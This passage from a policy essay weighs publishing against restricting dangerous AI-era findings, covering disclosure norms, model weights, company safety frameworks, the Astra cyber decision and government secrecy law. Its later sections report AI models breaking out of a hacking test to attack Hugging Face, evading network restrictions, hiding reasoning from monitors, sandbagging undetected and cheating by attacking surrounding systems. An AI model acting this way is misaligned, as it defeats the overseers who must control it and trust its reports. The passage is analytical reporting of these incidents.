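4. The finder publishes the flaw, normally after the patch is out. If the vendor has let the deadline pass without a good reason, the finder may publish anyway.

The deadline matters because the finder and the vendor want different things. Fixing a flaw costs the vendor money and embarrasses it, and customers don't complain about a flaw they don't know exists. A publication date puts pressure on the vendor to act, because customers will then learn about the flaw. Publication also gives users a reason to install the patch, and lets other researchers check that the patch works and look for the same mistake in other programs.

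*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why disclosing flaws usually works for software. Engineers can often write a patch within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Many programs then update themselves over the internet, and a fix to a website takes effect at once. Attackers may well find the flaw on their own, because software has a constant supply of flaws, so secrecy would not protect users for long.

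A weakness in the mathematics of encryption meets fewer of these conditions. No single vendor maintains the mathematics, so the finder may have to warn thousands of organizations, and each warning makes a leak more likely. Replacing an encryption method takes years, so a deadline of a few weeks would expose nearly everyone, but setting no deadline removes the pressure that makes the procedure work. The lattice papers avoided this problem because the attack was impractical and nobody needed an urgent patch. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, wishes that people had waited for the disclosure and points out that cryptographers already plan for their algorithms to fail one day.

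### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper because AI researchers were borrowing conclusions from computer security without checking that the same conditions held in AI. Their framework compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It leaves out the wider benefits of open science, such as economic growth. If a publication would help attackers more, that is a reason not to publish, but the wider benefits could still outweigh it.

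Publication helps attackers little if they would have had the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this *counterfactual possession*. Publication also helps attackers little if they cannot *absorb and apply* the research. Their ability to do so depends on whether they read and understand it, how much of the knowledge they need is in it, and whether they can use defensive knowledge offensively, for example by studying a detector's design to learn how to evade it.

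What defenders gain depends on the same two factors and three others: how many more people will work on a solution, whether an effective one is possible, and how hard it is to get it to everyone at risk. The result is very different for a software flaw than for a design for a new pathogen.

| Factor | Flaw in a widely used program | Design for a new pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, because flaws are plentiful | Less often, if the design took a scientific advance |
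| Can attackers apply it? | Easily, if the publication includes working attack code | With difficulty, because they also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill |
| Would defenders have it anyway? | Perhaps not, because one flaw is hidden among many | They know the general danger, but perhaps not this design |
| Can defenders apply it? | Yes, engineers can start on a patch at once | Partly, for screening and early work on treatments |
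| Will more people work on a solution? | Yes, and one competent team may be enough | Yes, but they need specialist training and laboratories |
| Is an effective solution possible? | Usually, and it removes the flaw | Perhaps not; HIV still has no vaccine |
| How hard is the solution to spread? | Often easy, through automatic updates | Hard, because health services must reach whole populations |

Most of the answers for the software flaw favour publication, provided the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. The main argument for publishing the pathogen design is that few people could use it. That protection may weaken, because the design would stay public while equipment became cheaper and AI became better at guiding novices. A wrong decision in either direction would also matter more because the possible harm is so severe.

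Publication helps attackers most when they fall into what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in 2020, and AI has probably changed which attackers fall into that zone. A skilled attacker with a strong model may now make the discovery without reading the paper, which supports the case for openness. But a model may also help an unskilled attacker follow a paper he once couldn't have used. Supporters of openness tend to think about the most capable adversaries, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging all wrongdoers by them.

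They also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same result. If every group reasons this way, nobody holds anything back. They think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This weakens the case of a company that publishes something dangerous only because a competitor was about to, but it does not defeat Goldwasser's argument, which concerns adversaries who would make a discovery in secret and use it.

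### Hazards with no quick fix

The main objection to open publication is that defenders cannot always use what they learn. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out the master key for a building from one of its ordinary keys. He acknowledged that no simple countermeasure was fully effective, short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing such a flaw was normal practice in computer security, but mechanical locks cannot be fixed with a software update.

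Some knowledge helps defenders even less. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge, which does not help anyone build a better bunker. If AI uncovers a cheap route to a weapon with no defence, publishing it would show attackers how to build the weapon, while everyone else could do little with the warning.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that defenders can often stop the harm at a later step even if they cannot remove the weakness itself. They call for *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, and oppose nonproliferation, by which they mean policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI. One example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords. An AI model has no information about whether the person requesting a persuasive email is a marketer or a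 thief, so the developer cannot block one without obstructing the other. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training protect people regardless of who wrote the message.

They make the same case for biology. An attacker with the information to make a pathogen still needs materials, specialized equipment and practical skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track access to dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

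The best historical evidence for openness comes from software. When worms began spreading through computer networks, defenders responded with better browsers and operating systems, faster patching, and bounties for people who reported flaws, rather than by restricting access to the internet. Researchers also freely released *fuzzers*, programs that feed software unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers find far more flaws than a person could find unaided, and they helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems.

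Restrictions, by contrast, can fail all at once. Kapoor and Narayanan say nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they expect well-funded adversaries to match the leading models within months. A society that relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly exposed after a single leak or a breakthrough that made training cheap.

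They accept that the transition may be painful. In the early years of internet worms, attackers had such an advantage that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. They expect real risks now for schools, hospitals and power grids, and concede that governments have done little to prepare. Their remedy therefore depends on public institutions doing what they have mostly failed to do so far. Even a well-run programme would take time, and a finding published before the defences were ready would do damage in the meantime.

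Resilience is also a better argument against restricting AI tools than for publishing any particular finding. A government could tell companies that make synthetic DNA, in confidence, which orders to refuse. Hospitals can stock protective equipment without seeing a pathogen's design. For a hazard with no quick fix, defenders could do much of what Kapoor and Narayanan recommend while the dangerous details stayed secret.

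### Publishing model weights

Openness is hardest to defend for a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and pass it on. The developer cannot monitor these uses or take the model back.

This dispute goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI temporarily withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text-writing model, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. OpenAI called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University soon reproduced the model and published their version, to show that a determined attacker could do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, complained that OpenAI had held the model back for several months, when software flaws are often disclosed after only about a month.

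Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison with software is misleading, because many harmful uses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. They exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no vendor can patch. Detectors can help, but publishing a detector may teach attackers to evade it. Researchers built a model called Grover to write fake news for others to study. They found that articles that had slipped past their detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

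There are serious arguments for publishing model weights anyway. If only a few companies have powerful models, only their staff can study them closely for safety problems. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that when many products depend on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Enforcing a ban on publishing weights would require licences for releasing models and perhaps limits on sharing research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a ban would gain much, because they estimate that publicly available models are only months behind the best closed ones.

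But a few months can matter a great deal. Coordinated disclosure depends on a delay of weeks, and its supporters think those weeks determine whether a flaw is repaired or leads to disaster. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, saying that testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. The gap is also short partly because developers choose to publish weights. It would probably widen if the leading publishers stopped, so a developer cannot treat the gap as fixed and conclude that its own release is harmless.

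A developer that publishes the weights of a model capable of research also releases whatever the model will later help people discover. The developer cannot ask who could use those undiscovered hazards or whether anyone can fix them, as researchers can when they find a single flaw. Defenders would have a head start only if they found the hazards first with the same model.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious about open model releases than their general position might suggest. They list early-warning systems and whistleblower protection among the measures that would help whatever AI turns out to be, but they put open releases in a separate category because these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. For now, they want governments to promote open releases cautiously and be ready to change course. Changing course would stop the next release, but anyone who had downloaded earlier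 models would still have them.

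## The case for danger thresholds and restricted release

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so supporters of danger thresholds want developers to write down in advance which capabilities would be too dangerous to release without protection. Developers would then test new models for those capabilities and hold back any model that crosses a threshold until the protection exists. A company that has just spent a fortune on a model will be tempted to find it safe enough, but a threshold it published a year earlier is harder to ignore.

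The policy also offers the option of restricting a release to vetted users, a middle course between publishing and withholding. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it shared with selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing.

AI developers were restricting releases before they set danger thresholds. OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2 in early 2019, then released them in order of size, looking for signs of misuse after each, until it published the largest in November. But it had not said in advance what evidence would make it go faster or stop. Since 2023, the leading companies have written safety frameworks that are supposed to set such conditions before a model exists.

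### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the easiest to follow step by step:

1. Name a risk. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It counts only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
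2. Model how the harm would occur. For biology, one such path starts with a person who has only basic training and uses the model's advice to make a known pathogen.
3. Set thresholds. A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and *Critical* if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.
4. Test. OpenAI decides beforehand what score on an automated test would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker might get around refusals. Experts can follow up with slower studies.
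5. Add safeguards. A High model needs them before release. A Critical model also needs them during development, since it could do serious damage from inside the company.
6. Decide. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, covers the same steps but specifies less in advance. Anthropic says AI is developing too fast for it to specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. It asks instead for "a strong argument" that the risk is low. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers its models pose and its reasons for going ahead. Its chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling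 Officer make the final decision. Google DeepMind has a similar policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, whose thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels.

### Known and novel weapons

OpenAI and Anthropic both set one threshold for biological and chemical weapons that already exist and another for weapons that nobody has made. Their thresholds are similar, but they promise different responses.

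| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's threshold | The model helps a novice create a known threat (High) | The model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known or new one without human help (Critical) |
| OpenAI's response | Safeguards before release | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that are good enough |
| Anthropic's threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | The model replaces a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, for a well-funded team |
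| Anthropic's response | Filters on the model's answers, vetting of exempt users, and security against theft | At least the same protections over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on the most worrying threats |

The first threshold, for known weapons, measures how much a model helps a novice, because information about these weapons already exists and most people who might misuse it lack the skill. The second, for new weapons, measures whether a model can replace experts, because developing such a weapon takes rare expertise. For the second threshold, Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

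On paper, OpenAI promises the stronger response. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such models well enough to defeat even well-resourced attackers, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone. Its plan to identify the most concerning threats for policymakers is sensible, but attackers would want to steal the resulting list.

A developer cannot responsibly test for the second threshold by asking a model to design a new pathogen and then building it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four substitute tests of the company's latest flagship model. In three of them, the model has to predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments, so it cannot have memorized the answers. One of those three covers how small changes to a well-studied human protein affect what the protein does. Astra scored 0.40 on that test, below the threshold of 0.60, and it also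 fell short on the other three tests in the set. OpenAI therefore left it at High for biology.

OpenAI admits that the thresholds for the three new tests were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It was also retiring an older test, in which some versions of the model had inferred from a label in the test's files that each question had only one right answer. The new results are decent evidence that Astra is not yet an outstanding designer of biological molecules, but weaker evidence that it could not help an expert in some way that no test imitates.

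### Hazards the frameworks do not name

A hazard must meet five criteria before OpenAI adds it to its tracked list:

- Somebody can describe a path from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can test for the capability.
- The harm would be severe.
- People could not already cause it with older tools, such as those available in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or nobody could remedy it.

These criteria keep the list short enough to test against, but they leave out any hazard that nobody understands yet, such as the weaknesses in encryption that AI models found in 2026. A cautious employee could have predicted years earlier that a model might discover a mathematical shortcut through the encryption that protects banks. Testing for that ability would have been much harder, because testers have no known answers to check against when the mathematics is undiscovered. A developer could check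 whether a model rediscovers recent attacks that it has never seen, which might give some warning. But the most convincing proof that a model can find such a weakness is that it finds one, and by then the company already has a dangerous finding.

OpenAI keeps a second list, of *research categories*, for hazards that don't meet the criteria but deserve study. They include nuclear and radiological threats, models that copy themselves and resist shutdown, and *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The list lets the company work on dangers it can't yet measure, but only those someone has already thought of.

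Companies can also remove hazards from their lists. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this argument "entirely unpersuasive", because needing society's help does not excuse the company from doing its part. Google DeepMind, which had similar models, later reached the opposite conclusion and added harmful manipulation to its framework.

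A longer list would help only to a point, because someone has to think of each risk on it. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing safety tests for concentrating on known hazards and neglecting unforeseeable ones. Its own tests cover 94 kinds of risk, including the faster discovery of harmful knowledge in its section on science, but they have the same limit.

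Even for a named hazard, it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* uses lying as an example. If a model lies once in a hundred tests, researchers know that it can lie, but if it never does, they know only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

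European law is broader than the companies' lists, and California law is narrower. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for both sets of rules. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit these rules.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it must assess four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks that their models could pose to society at large. But the Code cannot supply a reliable method for finding a danger that nobody has imagined, so a developer could search in good faith and still miss it.

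California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers only expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, models that escape control, and cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a model discovered a way to break encryption and a person used it to rob banks, the harm would probably fall outside this definition, because the person, not the model, carried out the attack.

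The safeguards these rules call for, such as refusals, vetted access and protection against theft, limit what people can do with a model, but none of the rules deals directly with a dangerous finding.

Anthropic's policy comes closest. It sets several thresholds, including one for models that could automate the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development. Such a model would presumably produce important findings all the time. For now, Anthropic tests only whether models can automate AI research, which it considers easier to assess. Its planned response includes logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. A developer could search similar logs for dangerous results, but would still have to decide what to do with them.

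### The Astra decision

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at its Critical level, for cybersecurity, so it is the best evidence so far of whether a threshold changes what a company does. In an accident in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later. Astra was not involved, but the accident affected what followed.

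OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold. A model reaches this threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop ways to exploit them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

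OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the delays and extra computing power that its precautions required. OpenAI had stopped one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If the monitoring system reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm; otherwise, OpenAI expected them to pause the work.

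The large run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. Astra scored perfectly on a test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. Working with experts, the model also found ways to break out of a well-protected browser and take control of an operating system.

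Those two unknown flaws are findings in the strict sense. OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers, which is ordinary coordinated disclosure.

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly but restricted access to its most dangerous skills. The standard version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A small group of testers received fuller access first, with more defenders to follow through an OpenAI programme called Daybreak Blue. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, OpenAI adds separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards could mistake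 legitimate activity for misuse.

The threshold clearly had some effect. OpenAI gave up time and computing power, and told the public why. But OpenAI began the two-week pause in response to the Hugging Face attack, so the threshold did not cause all of the delay.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept its own rule. In its April 2025 framework, the company promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework did not specify them, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it was still promising a revision. In the meantime it slowed work on Astra without stopping it altogether, decided what the new safeguards should be, and judged them sufficient. It announced that judgment and the Critical designation on the same day, 25 days after its first warning.

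OpenAI can fairly reply that it acted before it was certain and paused the work that lacked protection. But outsiders had no Critical standard from before August to compare Astra's safeguards against. The main advantage of this policy is supposed to be deciding in advance, and OpenAI had set the threshold in advance but not the requirements for crossing it safely.

### Developers grade themselves

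This was not unique to Astra. OpenAI and Anthropic choose which risks to track, write the thresholds, select the tests and judge their own safeguards. OpenAI promises outside testing only if it thinks a model warrants it, and "when available and feasible". A company can usually find that it has met its own standards if they are vague. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high, and says it is very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need from its safeguards against misuse.

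Supporters reply that openness makes self-assessment more honest. Anthropic promises to show its complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, who can report violations anonymously. Employees who know the technology may well notice a bad argument that a regulator would miss, though they have a financial interest in the company's success. Anthropic will also pay a third party to check about once a year whether it followed its procedures.

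Anthropic has gone further by planning external reviews by people who must have no financial interest in the company. They will receive a nearly complete report and publish their criticisms, including any objection to what Anthropic has removed from the public version. But the full review is compulsory only if a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits too much for an outsider to judge it, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, asks for a review. The reviewers also see the report only after the chief executive has approved it, although Anthropic says it would like to move the review earlier.

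Embedded outside evaluators would be a stronger check. They would answer to an independent organization but work inside the company, with access to its staff and unreleased models. Unlike a reviewer who receives a report every few months, they could watch a decision like the one on Astra as the company made it, and they might learn of a dangerous finding within days.

Evaluators who can report only to the company improve its judgment but cannot overrule it. Letting them go to a government or the public gives the company a reason to keep them away from its most sensitive work. Every evaluator who learns the details of a dangerous finding could also leak them. A reasonable arrangement might let evaluators report that a serious finding exists, and whether the company is following its own rules, without disclosing the technical details.

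### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

A threshold works only if the developer is willing to stop at it. The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this commitment with a weaker one.

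Anthropic now promises to delay if it has a model that can automate AI research and is clearly ahead of its competitors, but only for as long as it believes its lead is significant. It has made other promises that apply if it can be confident that its rivals are taking similar care. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research at the frontier.

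OpenAI adopted a similar exception in 2025. If it can confirm that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may reduce its own safeguards. It would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the competitor, and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

The argument is strong when rivals are only months behind, because one company's pause then gains little time. But every company can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all do, none will pause. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and this advice applies just as well to companies. Anthropic has partly followed it by setting out in its policy what it thinks all developers should do at each threshold, alongside what it promises to do itself. If competition is a major part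 of its case for going ahead with a risky model, its board and the Trust must both approve the decision.

That is more honest than a pledge that Anthropic would have broken under pressure. It also protects less, because the exception covers the most likely emergency, in which several companies approach a dangerous capability at the same time. OpenAI's behaviour since August shows that a developer sometimes slows down in a race anyway. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it has held back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

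### Models that stay inside the company

Holding back a release protects the public only if the model is safe inside the company that built it. In November 2026, the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had warned about unreleased models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* summarizes the article. Some models had reportedly hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. In some tests, staff had reportedly found the models difficult or even impossible to control. According to Business Today, some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

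The sources are anonymous, and their accounts do not show how common these failures are. But OpenAI had published similar evidence on the day it released Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal anything incriminating there. When researchers told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test, it could do so without the monitors noticing.

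Astra was following instructions when it did this, and in other respects it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable. This problem especially affects thresholds, because if a model can hide an ability from its testers, the developer will not know that it has crossed the threshold.

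Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and two incidents at OpenAI support this. The models that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got around its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

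The companies have responded by applying safeguards earlier. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out, so that engineers can find the gaps. It has also built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the training of a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI has also begun to write *safety cases*, structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe for a particular use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September the company still called them an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

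These measures suit a dangerous model much better than a dangerous finding. A developer can stop a model in 35 seconds, but an employee who has read the model's result still knows it. OpenAI and Anthropic discovered the weaknesses in encryption while testing unreleased models, so no decision about release could have prevented the discovery. Their published thresholds did not specify whom to inform. They took the findings to the US government, which had its own uses for knowledge of how to break encryption.

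## The case for government control of dangerous findings

OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about the weaknesses in encryption and kept the details secret, but another company might have published them. Supporters of government control think no company, even a well-meaning one, should make that choice alone.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five laboratories have made the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory wants to serve the public and will publish only if it judges publication safe, but each has an independent 10% chance of getting this wrong. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one publishes. The outcome depends on the laboratory that is most optimistic about safety, because once it publishes, the caution of the others makes no difference.

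Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this problem its name. They compare it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth. If *N* parties can each release a finding, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging that release would do good, the chance of a wrong release is:

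1 − (1 − p)^N

With *p* at 10%, the result depends heavily on who has to agree:

| Number of laboratories | Chance of wrong release if any one can publish | Chance of wrong release if a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.1% |

Adding laboratories makes a bad release more likely under one rule and much less likely under the other, even though the laboratories are equally fallible under both.

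These figures are correct only if the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Companies that hire from the same universities and read the same threat assessments will often make the same mistakes. If their errors matched perfectly, the risk for five laboratories would fall back to 10%, so the risk for similar companies is probably between 10% and 41%. But these figures also depend on everyone acting for the common good. A company that expects fame or revenue from a discovery is likely to misjudge the discovery's safety more than one time in ten.

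The curse is strongest when the harm is modest compared with the uncertainty about it. In the paper's main model, each party estimates the value of a release with a random error. If the harm equals one standard deviation of that error, each party has about a 16% chance of thinking the release beneficial. With only four parties, there is about a 50% chance that at least one goes ahead. Nearly everyone would recognize an obvious catastrophe, but AI may produce hazards that nobody has studied, and even competent people could be badly wrong about those.

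Even so, the government doesn't necessarily have to decide. Bostrom and colleagues point out that each party could correct for the curse by asking what it should believe if it were the only one in favour of release. In one version of their model, where releases are as likely to be good as bad, a party should release only if it estimates a benefit of at least 0.54 standard deviations when one other party could act, and at least 1 when three others could. The parties could also share their evidence, or take a vote and respect the result.

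But these remedies are hard to apply to a dangerous secret. A laboratory may not know how many others have made the discovery, and asking them could reveal it. A vote among rivals would also give every voter a copy of the finding, and nobody could punish a laboratory that lost the vote and published anyway. A government can consult people who have security clearances and prosecute anyone who leaks the finding. But a single official with a 10% error rate would still make mistakes, so the table supports using a panel of reviewers rather than one powerful office.

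The historical record gives the argument less support, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, points out that the original paper concedes this. Many advances began with dissidents whose contemporaries would have stopped them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful rebels may simply be easier to remember than harmful ones. They also suggest that scholars used to defer too much to authority, which would have offset the curse, whereas science now rewards originality and being first. Both answers are plausible, but neither gives a government a reason to suppress ordinary research. The case for control is strongest for the few findings whose release could do great, irreversible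 harm.

### What secrecy law can reach

The US government can classify information that it owns, produces or controls. A discovery that a private AI company makes with its own money normally falls outside that power. Congress has made some exceptions, and agencies have tried to fill other gaps by persuasion.

The broadest exception is in the Atomic Energy Act, which creates a category called *restricted data*. It covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials they need, and the use of those materials to produce energy. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, until the government releases it. A physicist working alone at home can therefore create restricted data without having seen a classified document.

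The government tested this law against the press in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, prepared an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. According to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew the mechanism, and each had kept it secret. The magazine's staff had pieced it together and believed that nuclear secrecy let a small security elite make policy without public scrutiny. A federal judge temporarily blocked the article, but the government dropped its case after others published similar material, and the magazine printed the article. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule violates the constitutional right to free speech.

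Congress could create a similar category for AI findings, but it would have to describe the category in advance. That is feasible for nuclear weapons because the subject is narrow and the materials are distinctive. A rule that made every new method of breaking codes secret as soon as it was discovered would apply to thousands of academic cryptographers and stop them from testing the encryption that everyone uses. A narrower rule could miss the next hazard.

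Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency finds that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. An inventor who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years, and one who complies can ask for compensation. The Act lets the government silence private people, but only those who apply for patents, and a company that finds a mathematical weakness in encryption has little reason to apply for one.

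Cryptographers learned about this power in 1978, when the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It withdrew the order after protests. The head of the NSA, Bobby Inman, then looked for an arrangement that researchers might accept, and in 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask an author to change a paper or not publish it, and the author could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

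Voluntary review avoided a fight over free speech and gave the NSA early notice of what some academics were doing. But the people who most wanted to publish something dangerous could ignore it, and they are the ones the unilateralist's curse is about. It also became less useful as the field grew and more of the work took place abroad. The companies' decision to consult the agencies about encryption in 2026 had the same strength and weakness, because it was also voluntary.

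### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

A government that receives a finding must also decide what to do with it. For software flaws, the United States has a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. The process drew public attention in April 2014, after researchers revealed a flaw called Heartbleed in a widely used encryption program. The flaw let attackers read passwords and keys from a server's memory. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this.

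The White House published the current rules in 2017. They work roughly as follows:

1. An agency that finds or buys knowledge of a flaw checks whether the public already knows about it. If not, the agency submits the flaw for review.
2. Other agencies say whether they have an interest in it. An intelligence agency may want to use it to spy, while a civilian department may be worried about hospitals or banks that run the software.
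3. A board from intelligence, military, law-enforcement and civilian departments weighs the value of the flaw against the danger to people who use the software.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the government tells the vendor, which can write a patch. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the decision later.

This process is the closest thing the government has to a rule for dangerous findings, and it sensibly requires the agencies that want to use a flaw to argue with those that want to fix it. But Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the process favors secrecy and probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If he is right, it didn't cover the weaknesses that AI models found in 2026. The process is also designed for flaws that somebody can fix once they know about them. A pathogen design has no vendor to notify, so the board would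 have to choose among hospitals, vaccine makers and DNA suppliers, each of which might need only part of the information.

### The bird flu papers

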